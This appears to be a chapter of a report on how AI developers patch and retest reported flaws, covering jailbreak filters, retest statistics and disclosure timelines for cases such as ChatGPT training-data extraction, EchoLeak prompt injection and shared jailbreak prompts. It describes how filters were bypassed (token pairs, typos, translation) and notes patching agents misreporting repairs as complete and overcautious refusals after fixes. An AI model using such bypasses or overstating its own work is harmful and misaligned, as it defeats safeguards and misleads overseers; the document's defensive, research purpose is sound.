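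Changing the system prompt is easy but unreliable. In tests on three small models, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) found that attacks succeeded 68% to 70% of the time without protection and 28% to 57% of the time with a written safety prompt. A prefix trained for the purpose reduced the rate to zero. A system prompt also protects only the products that use it. If the pharmacy added a warning about decimal commas to its chatbot's system prompt, other companies using Model A through the API would still get the wrong doses.

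Restricting a tool is often the best repair for an agent, because ordinary code enforces the limit regardless of the model's output. If the travel assistant has a permission step, hidden text may still manipulate the model, but the passport number isn't sent unless the customer approves. However, people who see many such requests may approve them without reading them. Engineers also have something specific to repair when an attack relies on ordinary software vulnerabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that combined such vulnerabilities with hijacking the agent, and OpenAI fixed it in one business day.

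Retraining changes a model more deeply than other repairs do, but it usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gating a capability from shaping it. Training a model to refuse only gates the capability, since another jailbreak could still reach the knowledge. To shape it, a developer would have to leave the knowledge out of the training data or erase it afterwards. Current erasure methods are fragile, and much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses.

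Researchers are also trying to edit a few weights instead of retraining the whole model. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) used this method to repair single failures in models that write code, then measured the effect on unrelated problems. A code-similarity score fell by 0.14% and 2.03% on two large models and by 4.11% on a small one. These side effects are modest for one repair, but a developer with hundreds of reports would have to check whether they accumulate.

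Withdrawing a model works at once, but every user loses access to it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone for nearly three weeks in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Returning to an earlier version is less disruptive if that version lacks the flaw.

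Engineers can combine these changes, for instance by blocking the reported text on Monday and updating the filter by Friday. They should remove the text block before they retest, at least on a test copy. Otherwise the block will stop the original prompt, and the test won't show whether the updated filter would have stopped it.

### Rapid patching from a few examples

Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, assumed that no defence stops every jailbreak, so they studied how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they took one successful example and had a language model generate as many as 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on the imitations and ordinary user messages.

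Averaged over three models, the retrained filter cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by 99.6%, and that of variants that disguised the request in a new way by 93.6%. Across both sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, but only about 1.3% of the time when they used all the imitations.

Real attackers would probably succeed more often, because the researchers chose the variants in advance and nobody could probe the repaired system and adapt. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the patching works may design jailbreaks around it. The repaired filter refused hardly any more harmless messages than before, but the researchers think this is partly because the training and the test drew on the same public collection of conversations.

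A filter also becomes less effective as jailbreaks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained one on a single month of data and found that it eventually became ineffective, though the jailbreaks changed fairly slowly. Regular updates can keep up with gradual change, but they help much less when somebody invents a technique unlike anything in the training data.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid patching of a commercial filter sold by the security company Sangfor. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples, and the system writes about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. For a new harmful subject such as gambling, the harmless half covers the same subject, so the filter is trained on both requests for help with gambling and requests for material that discourages it. Without harmless examples on the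 same subject, the filter could learn to block every mention of gambling.

The system took 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months it closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These figures are Sangfor's own, since two of the researchers work there, and a threat counted as closed when the filter met the company's standard for release. A jailbreak may also have circulated for some time before anyone had 30 examples of it.

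Developers can also look for examples of attacks on their own. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for ways to hijack the company's browser agent so that engineers can patch the flaws before real attackers exploit them.

How fast a developer must patch depends on how long an attacker needs to do harm. Clymer and colleagues work this out for a hypothetical developer in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The developer collects jailbreaks from its output filter, the internet and a bounty. It adds them to the training data for the assistant and its filters, and updates these models every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is still on course to exceed that limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards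 or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. They assumed that a novice needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response would be in time. They call the month arbitrary and their model's numbers highly uncertain. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days, and even daily patches might come too late. Peng and colleagues similarly doubt that rapid patching is enough where a single answer could do great damage.

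Daily patching also complicates testing. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can ask the model every question in one afternoon, before the next patch, but a real attacker may be able to use only a few answers a day. During tests, the hypothetical developer therefore also patches after every three successful answers. Clymer and colleagues suggest a separate test of the patching, in which the developer edits one jailbreak into several versions and gives each to a different tester. If most of the versions still work after the next patch, the patch is too specific to the original jailbreak.

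### Retesting after the repair

Suppose Developer A says it has repaired a flaw that made Model A drop the decimal comma from doses written in Portuguese. The finder starts by repeating the original questions with the same settings, in a new conversation each time. If the old version is still available, the finder should ask it the same questions on the same day. If the old version also passes, that suggests the test is faulty or the flaw depended on something nobody recorded.

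The finder also has to know which model answered. Fable 5 sends flagged prompts to an older model, and according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell which of the two was answering when Fable 5 launched. If Developer A did something similar, the finder might conclude that the repair worked when the repaired model had never received the questions.

Passing the original questions proves little if the developer trained on them, so the finder also needs variants the developer has not seen. Transluce withholds some attack examples for this reason. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) produces variants systematically, using a language model to write, for each harmful prompt, ten rewordings, two translations and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling.

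Canesse and colleagues used these to compare four methods of steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, in this case to make it refuse. On each of four small models, the best method made the model refuse between 88% and 96% of the original prompts and their variants, so none of the repairs was complete. A developer can give its filter a harder test by leaving one type of jailbreak out of the training data and then testing on that type, as *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does.

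The finder should next test the repair in other languages, through other access routes and in long conversations. German and French leaflets also use decimal commas, so a repair that works only in Portuguese has not fixed the cause. The API, the pharmacy's website and any other service that offers the model may each have their own filters and instructions, so each needs its own test. OpenAI has a standing set of safety tests that includes several languages and conversations of many turns.

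Testers can easily neglect harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything passes all the tests described so far. Canesse and colleagues add ten harmless prompts for each harmful one. Five copy its structure, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. One steering method lowered Llama 8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, only from 68.28% to 68.21%, but it cut the share of these harmless prompts that the model answered from 97% to 71%. A developer that checked only the MMLU score would have missed most of this damage. Another method cut the share answered by Gemma 4B from 99% to 28%.

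For the pharmacy, harmless test questions might include how to store the medicine or how many tablets are in the box. If Model A tells everyone to ask a pharmacist after the repair, it no longer overstates doses, but it has stopped being useful.

All of this needs repeating after each update to the model, its filters, its system prompt or its tools, since any such update can bring the flaw back. The developer can automate most of the work. Outside finders often won't hear about updates to a hosted model, so it is more practical for them to retest on a fixed schedule, such as once a month.

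### How many tries are enough

When a flaw appears only sometimes, a clean retest may be luck. If it appears in a share *p* of independent tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flaw that appears in 1% of tries has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries, so more than a third of testers who tried 100 times would miss it and might report that it was gone. OpenAI's rule that an attack must work half the time makes reproduction far easier, since five tries would reveal such an attack 97% of the time.

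The same reasoning gives a 95% upper bound on the rate after a clean test. The bound is the rate at which *n* tries would all come up clean only 5% of the time, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 30 or more tries, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Tries with no sign of the flaw | 95% upper bound on its rate | Chance of seeing it at least once if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
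| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Before the repair, Model A overstated the dose in 13% of answers. At that rate, it would answer 30 questions in a row correctly only about 1.5% of the time, so a clean run of 30 is good evidence that the repair had some effect. But it is weak evidence that the flaw is gone, because a model that still got 5% of doses wrong would pass the same test 21% of the time. Even after 300 clean answers, the error rate could still be as high as 1%.

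The developer has to fix the number of tries in advance, because rerunning a test until it passes will probably produce a pass even if the flaw remains. If the true error rate is 5%, five runs of a 30-question test have a 70% chance of including at least one with no errors. If one error turns up in 300 tries, the developer should report it and raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%.

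These calculations also assume that the tries are independent, but tries with similar questions often aren't. *Safe by Accident* (2026), a study of unsafe code written by language models, accounts for this by treating all the solutions to one task as a group when it calculates its margins of error. Suppose the finder asks about 10 leaflets 30 times each and sees no errors. If the model always misreads certain leaflets and never misreads the others, those 300 tries count as only 10, and the upper bound is 26%. Asking about 300 different leaflets once each is better.

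A low rate is less reassuring for a jailbreak, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each will probably get through. Fable 5's filter may do better than this, because it may block the same prompt every time, and a long series of blocked attempts could get an account suspended. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The upper bound applies only to the prompts in the test, and an attacker will look for others.

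### Why "fixed" needs a stated test

A developer may say that a flaw is fixed because the reported prompt no longer works, while the finder may say that it is not fixed because a reworded prompt still works. Both can be right about what they tested. They can avoid this argument by agreeing on the test before the repair starts, including the pass mark and who will run it. For example, *Safe by Accident* counts a code repair as successful only if the program works and no crash scenario makes it fail.

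For the dosage error, the finder and Developer A could publish a statement like this:

> On 2 July 2026, Model A version 4.3 overstated no doses in its answers to 300 questions through the API, each about a different Portuguese leaflet that Developer A had not seen. The 95% upper bound on the rate of overstated doses is 1%. The pharmacy's website overstated no doses in its answers to 100 questions, for an upper bound of 3%. Model A correctly answered 294 of 300 harmless questions about the same leaflets, compared with 296 before the repair. The finder will repeat the test monthly.

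A reader can see from this that nobody has tested German leaflets and that the evidence for the website is weaker. A pharmacist can also judge whether a possible error rate of 1% is acceptable. It may well be too high, in which case the pharmacy could display the leaflet's own dosage line beside every answer, whatever the test result.

The pass mark should depend on how serious the harm is. A developer might accept one rude answer in 100, but for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, it should want the jailbreak to fail in thousands of tries and a skilled team to look for new variants. For the companion chatbot, whose flaw has no short test, the developer can describe what it changed and measure whether the behaviour has become rarer in long simulated conversations. It would do better to call that a mitigation than a fix.

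## How quickly and how thoroughly reported flaws have been fixed

Developers have blocked some reported attacks on AI models within days and taken months to block others. Even after a fix stopped the reported attack, slightly different ones often still worked. The speed and thoroughness of a fix therefore need separate measures. Speed is the time from the report until users are protected. Thoroughness is how much the fix blocks beyond the exact input reported, such as reworded versions, related attacks and the same attack on the developer's next model.

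### Seven disclosures and their dates

Few disclosures have a complete set of public dates. The table covers seven, and most of the dates come from the people who found the flaws.

| Flaw | Report and reply | First mitigation | Publication | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data extracted from ChatGPT | 30 August 2023; OpenAI discussed the attack with the finders | Around November 2023; exact date not public | 28 November 2023 | A variant still worked in January 2024 |
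| Bypass of that repair | 24 January 2024; OpenAI soon confirmed it | By 29 January 2024 | 19 March 2024 | The new filter blocked the finders' example |
| Transferable attack strings | Before publication; exact date not public | Not public | July 2023 | In a later test, transferred strings did no better than plain questions |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | Date not public; one of five organisations had replied when the finders submitted their paper | Not public, but visible in a GPT-3.5 version dated 6 November 2023 | 2023 | Reworded prompts worked again |
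| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025; Microsoft confirmed it and gave it a CVE number | May 2025 | June 2025 | Customers had nothing to install |
| Whisper Leak, in 28 providers' services | June 2025; several providers never answered | August 2025, at OpenAI and xAI | November 2025 | Some providers declined to fix it |
| Split-image attack on models that read images | About 90 days before a conference's proceedings; no reply when the finders revised their paper | Not public | 2026 | Not public |

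Publication dates are easy to look up because the people who find a flaw choose when to publish it. Only the developer knows exactly when it changed a hosted model, so outsiders usually have to infer the date of a fix from the first day the attack failed.

### Two repairs for one leak

In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could output its training data. They made the model repeat one word until its output drifted into other text, some of it copied from the internet. One example contained a real person's e-mail address and phone number. About $200 of queries yielded several megabytes of training data. To check that the text was copied and not merely plausible, they compared it with roughly ten terabytes of older web data. In their strongest setup, over 5% of the output consisted of exact 50-token copies.

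Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper, but the team didn't understand it until 31 July. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, 50 days after Nasr noticed the behaviour. Most measures of repair speed count from the report, so they leave out such delays, even though users are exposed during them.

OpenAI's first repair was a filter that rejected prompts that repeated a single token many times. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) is inconsistent about when the filter was added, saying in one place that it was in use by the time the research came out in November and in another that OpenAI added it afterwards. If the first account is right, the repair took at most 90 days. The earliest blocked request in the paper is from 4 January 2024, 127 days after the flaw was reported.

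Journalists who tried the attack after publication got different results. Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* reports that some of the study's prompts didn't work, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reports that ChatGPT had begun to flag the request to repeat a word forever as a breach of its rules. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a test of a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which still repeated a word and then produced random text. The journalist couldn't tell whether any of that text was training data. The three tests used different prompts and access routes, so their results don't contradict one another, but a customer who read all three reports would not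 have known whether OpenAI had closed the leak.

Breitenbach and Wood of Dropbox, which builds features on OpenAI's models, retested the attack during a regular security review. On 8 January they found that repeating a pair of tokens got past OpenAI's filter. GPT-3.5 then reproduced over 100 tokens from a software manual, and GPT-4 recited a passage from Genesis, though not every time. Dropbox reported this on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication. Five days after the report, Breitenbach and Wood saw that OpenAI had extended the filter to cover pairs. OpenAI let them publish after 55 days.

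Five days is very fast, probably because OpenAI only had to widen an existing filter. A customer worried about leaked data would care more about the 152 days between the first report and the second filter. Under Project Zero's rule for incomplete fixes, OpenAI would not have received a new notice period for the bypass.

Even the second filter addressed only the input. Nasr and colleagues had warned about this when they published. They noted that a firewall can drop any request containing a particular destructive command, but the database is still vulnerable if the program behind it treats users' text as instructions. They wrote that ChatGPT's underlying vulnerabilities are that the model memorises training data and that unusual inputs can push it out of its trained behaviour. Neither team's account shows that OpenAI changed what the model had memorised.

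It is also hard to test whether such a cause is gone. Before the attack, the best available tests for memorised text made ChatGPT look almost perfectly safe, but the repeated-word method drew out memorised text about 150 times as often. If OpenAI had tested its repair with the older tests, the repair would have passed whether or not it worked.

Dropbox noticed in April 2023 that repeated text made OpenAI's models ignore their instructions, and it published the finding that summer. At the time, Dropbox thought the strange output was hallucination. A triager with only that report would probably have rated the flaw minor. Its severity became clear only after another team compared the output with a huge web page index, which few finders or triagers have.

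Nasr and colleagues also sent drafts to the creators of five families of public models. Breitenbach and Wood later warned that their version of the attack works on many popular open-source models too. OpenAI's filter doesn't protect those models, so each company that runs one has to add its own filter.

### Transferable strings, EchoLeak and two recent disclosures

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program used a public model's weights to compute a string of text that made the model answer forbidden requests when added to them. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, but the companies have not published a dated account of their repairs.

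Later measurements suggest that strings made with this method had become useless or counterproductive against three models. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed new strings on Vicuna, a public model, and tried them on others. GPT-3.5 answered 44% of forbidden questions both with and without the strings. GPT-4 answered 36% with them and 38% without, and Google's PaLM 2 answered 27% with them and 47% without.

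This doesn't prove that the companies repaired the flaw. Zou and colleagues computed their strings against several models at once, which helps the strings transfer to other models, while Chu and colleagues used only one. When the attacker had the target's weights, the method also still raised the success rate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out a year after the attack, from 39% to 48%.

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mail and documents. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might later leak internal data without the employee clicking anything. Aim Labs, a security research team, reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details came out in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

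Microsoft took roughly four months to fix the flaw, longer than the usual 90 days. But the flaw exposed customers' data, so it fitted Microsoft's ordinary security process. That is probably why it has an identifying number and a repair date, which jailbreaks reported to a safety inbox usually lack.

Whisper Leak allows a fairer comparison between companies, because the researchers reported the same flaw to every provider in the same month. Some providers acted within about two months and others refused. The difficulty of the flaw can't explain much of that difference, though some providers' systems may have been harder to change. The split-image attack has no public repair date, so outsiders can't measure the speed or thoroughness of any fix.

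### Old jailbreak prompts on newer versions of GPT-3.5

Individual cases say little about how often repairs last. For that, researchers have run the same attacks on successive versions of a model.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similar prompts and took five from each of the 11 major groups, for a total of 55 common prompts. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade, and asked every question five times. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller groups. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

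| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Question alone | 55 common prompts, average | Best common prompt | 129 less common prompts, average | Best less common prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June, even though people were sharing these prompts openly. By November, most of them had stopped working. Of the 55 common prompts, 39 (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. However, three of the 129 less common prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Two came from the chat platform Discord and one from FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts.

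The November version seemed to react to the jailbreak prompts themselves. It refused even harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when Shen and colleagues attached the failed prompts. It answered plain forbidden questions as often as before, so OpenAI had not simply made it more cautious about those subjects. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. By then, plain forbidden questions worked 42% of the time, while those with a common jailbreak prompt attached worked only 10% of the time on average.

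That 42% sounds worse than it is because the forbidden questions included requests for legal opinions, financial advice and help with political lobbying, which many people would not consider dangerous. In March, the model answered 97% of plain questions about lobbying but only 5% of those about illegal activity. With the best jailbreak prompt, it answered all the questions about illegal activity.

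Shen and colleagues then reworded the prompts to test how thorough the fix was. Random typing errors in 1% of the words raised the best common prompt's success rate from 48% to 52%. Errors in 5% of the words raised it to 78%, and errors in 10% raised it to 86%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised the rate from 48% to 60%. An attacker usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original success rate, and fewer than four for the best prompt.

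The average prompt recovered less than the best one. Its success rate rose from 10% to 39% with 5% errors but only to 28% with 10% errors, perhaps because so many errors also made the instructions harder to follow. The repair therefore still gave some protection against a casual user who tried prompts at random, but little against someone willing to edit a good prompt a few times.

Separate filters would not have made up the difference. Shen and colleagues tried three on the March version. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. Filters have improved much since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to current products.

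### When a repaired version reaches users

Of 17 jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues retested the black-box ones, which need no access to a model's weights, every two weeks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 160 questions covering 16 kinds of forbidden content. The main change came on 16 February 2024, when OpenAI switched its default GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. After that, human-written prompts lost most of their effect, as did most attacks that hid a request in code or an uncommon language. The effectiveness of three automated methods that keep producing new prompts stayed fairly stable.

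OpenAI made the November version, which blocked most of Shen and colleagues' prompts, available on 6 November. But companies that asked its API for GPT-3.5 without naming a version kept getting the June model for another 102 days, until OpenAI switched the default. Many of them may not have known that they could choose another version. The developer itself caused this delay, whereas software flaws often persist because deployers don't install a patch.

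OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait, since changing the default can break customers' products. A company whose chatbot handles refunds, for instance, would want to test a new version first. Still, anyone measuring how quickly a flaw was fixed should record both when the fix became available and when it became the default.

GPT-4 showed the same problem more clearly. The default version was still the June 2023 one throughout the fortnightly tests, and most attacks worked about as well at the end as at the start. Two became slightly less effective, which Chu and colleagues attribute to minor updates, but their results can't show what those updates were.

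### Newer versions were sometimes easier to jailbreak

A later version can also undo an earlier improvement. In *Robustness Over Time* (2023, since extended to newer models), Liu, Cong and colleagues ran three automated attacks on ten versions of OpenAI's models. GPTFuzz makes random changes to known jailbreak templates. In PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak, a second scores the target's answer, and the first uses the score to improve the next attempt. TAP works similarly but explores several lines of attack and drops the unpromising ones. Because these methods produce new prompts, a developer can't defeat them just by blocking old ones. The table shows how often each version resisted the attacks, so higher numbers are better.

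| Version | Plain forbidden questions | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71% | 14% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 98% | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 54% | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91% | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85% | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69% | 14% | 63% | 72% |
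| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 54% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68% | 46% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 72% | 55% | 23% | 35% |

GPT-3.5 became much more resistant to jailbreak attacks in November 2023 but lost most of that gain two months later. GPT-4 became more resistant to all three attacks with each of two successive updates, but its resistance to GPTFuzz then fell from 54% to 14%. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, resistance to PAIR dropped from 63% to 11%. The next two versions of GPT-4o did better, but the last still resisted PAIR less than half as often as the oldest version of GPT-4.

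These percentages are only roughly comparable across columns. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 resisted TAP more often than it refused plain questions, which shouldn't happen if TAP always helps an attacker. An automated rewrite can change a question so that the model gives a harmless answer, which the grader counts as resistance. The grader was also a GPT-4 model and surely made mistakes. Comparisons within a column are safer, and drops of 40 or 50 percentage points are too large for grading errors to explain easily.

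The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 correctly labelled film reviews as positive or negative only 19% of the time, compared with 87% for the June version and 74% for the January version. Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required answer format, and they suspect that new safety systems were partly responsible. If they are right, the model may have resisted some jailbreaks because it was worse at following instructions in general. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about these versions for outsiders to confirm this.

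Some of OpenAI's repairs seem to have still worked in the January 2024 version. Chu and colleagues found that handwritten jailbreaks mostly failed on it, while Liu and colleagues found that it did poorly against automated ones. This could be because the model kept its defence against familiar prompts but lost some of its resistance to new ones.

Meta's models show a similar split. The next table gives attack success rates from Chu and colleagues, so lower numbers are better. Each column covers a small version of a successive Llama model.

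| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forbidden question | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| A popular handwritten prompt | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| The strongest automated search | 88% | 88% | 55% |

The handwritten prompt worked 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 but never on the two newer Llama models. PAIR became only slightly less effective, though on Llama 3.1 it worked little better than asking the question directly. The strongest attack, which starts from a template and searches at random for an addition that works, became a third less effective after the last update but still succeeded more than half the time.

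Liu and colleagues found that larger Llama models were often easier to jailbreak than smaller ones, so a developer can't assume that a fix tested on one size of model will work on another.

### How long skilled testers now need

All of these models are old. The newest OpenAI model in Liu and colleagues' table dates from November 2024, and developers have since added much stronger safeguards for dangerous subjects. More recent studies often report how long a skilled person takes to break a model, which is a more useful measure once the model resists ready-made prompts.

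The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Bounty testers also needed much longer to achieve a complete break after Anthropic's redesign, though that comparison rests on a single later break.

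Raising the time needed to find a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours is a real improvement and would discourage many people, but seven hours is still less than a working day. The measure also covers only the first person to find a jailbreak, because everyone else can copy it in seconds until the developer blocks it.

The value of that extra effort therefore depends on how fast the developer repairs flaws. Suppose an expert finds a new universal jailbreak every working day and the developer blocks each one five days later, as quickly as OpenAI extended its filter for Dropbox. After the first week, the expert would have about five that still worked at any time. If the developer needed only one day, the expert would have about one. To leave the expert with none most of the time, the developer would have to respond within hours or make each new jailbreak take weeks to find. This assumes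 that every search takes equally long, though a deep repair should make the next search harder.

### First repairs also fail in software

Software vendors, like AI developers, release incomplete fixes, which is why Project Zero needed a rule for them. A recent experiment tested whether repaired software resists a second attack, although AI agents made the repairs instead of a vendor's engineers.

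In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) asked three AI systems to patch 209 publicly known memory flaws, such as programs that read beyond the end of a stored list. The three systems' patches stopped the known attack in 178 (85%), 175 (84%) and 120 (57%) cases.

The researchers then tested repairs in five other programs, using flaws that mostly weren't public. They looked at 524 periods in which an agent had stopped the original attack and the researchers had tried at least one other attack. Another attack worked in 92 of them (18%). In some of these periods the agent hadn't finished its repair, so the share for finished repairs may be different.

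In a harsher version, an attacking agent could read each patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but it also won if the patch broke the program or failed to build. The rounds weren't independent, because the same agents kept working on the same code. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, they confirmed that a patch had stopped the first attack and that the attacker then got around it.

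The agents also judged their own repairs poorly. The researchers had scores for 12 repairs involving the non-public programs that an agent had reported as complete, and nine of them earned less than full marks. Human engineers may well do better, but the result is a good reason to have someone other than the repairer run the final test.

The 18% counts periods in which any second attack worked, while Shen and colleagues' figures measure how often a model answers forbidden questions, so comparing them can't show which field repairs flaws better. In both fields, blocking the original attack is clearly weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

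Ordinary software flaws and flaws in AI models differ in whether anyone knows a reliable repair. Programmers have long known how to fix the database flaw in Nasr and colleagues' comparison by keeping users' text separate from commands. When a model has memorised private data, its developer can filter more inputs or train a new model, but has no equally reliable way to remove the cause.

The speed of fixes is also better documented for software than for AI models. Project Zero counted every flaw it reported under the same rule, so it can calculate what share vendors patched on time. There seems to be no comparable count for AI models. The seven disclosures in the first table can't substitute for one because they involve different kinds of flaws and aren't a random sample.

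### What published cases leave out

The public record includes only cases that someone wanted to publish and was allowed to. A participant in a private bounty may never be able to say how long a fix took. Someone who reports a flaw and gets no reply may give up without writing about it. Barton-Cooper's unanswered e-mail to xAI is public only because he later wrote about it.

The typical repair speed is hard to estimate because finders choose which flaws to publish, and the error could go either way. Suppose a developer receives 100 valid reports and repairs 70 of the flaws within 90 days. Finders publish 28 of the repaired flaws. If they publish only three of the other 30, to protect users, the developer will appear to repair 90% of flaws on time. If they are angry about the delays and publish 24 of the 30, it will appear to repair only 54%.

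Developers may also respond faster to well-known finders. Dropbox was a business customer with a security team, and its report followed widely covered research. An independent researcher who sent the same two-token example might have waited longer than five days. But a developer may also move slowly on a famous flaw because it wants to be sure the fix works before journalists test it.

Published evidence on how thoroughly flaws are fixed probably makes the fixes look worse than they are, because a successful bypass of a well-known fix is more likely to be published than failed attempts. Shen and colleagues' study is biased in the opposite direction. Its prompts were all public or came from open chat groups, so OpenAI could have collected them and trained against them. Prompts that people sell or keep private may have survived much better than the 55 common ones.

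A list of accepted reports can omit problems that got a prompt response. Dropbox told OpenAI that certain short requests could keep GPT-4 running for more than ten minutes, which an attacker might use to run up costs or overload a service. OpenAI never confirmed this as a bug, but it added a time limit within days.

Figures on repair times leave out flaws that nobody reports. Nasr and colleagues estimated that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT before their attack, and as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had noticed how easily it could be made to output its training data. The repair came about three months after the report, but the flaw had existed before then, and the people whose details it exposed had no way of knowing.
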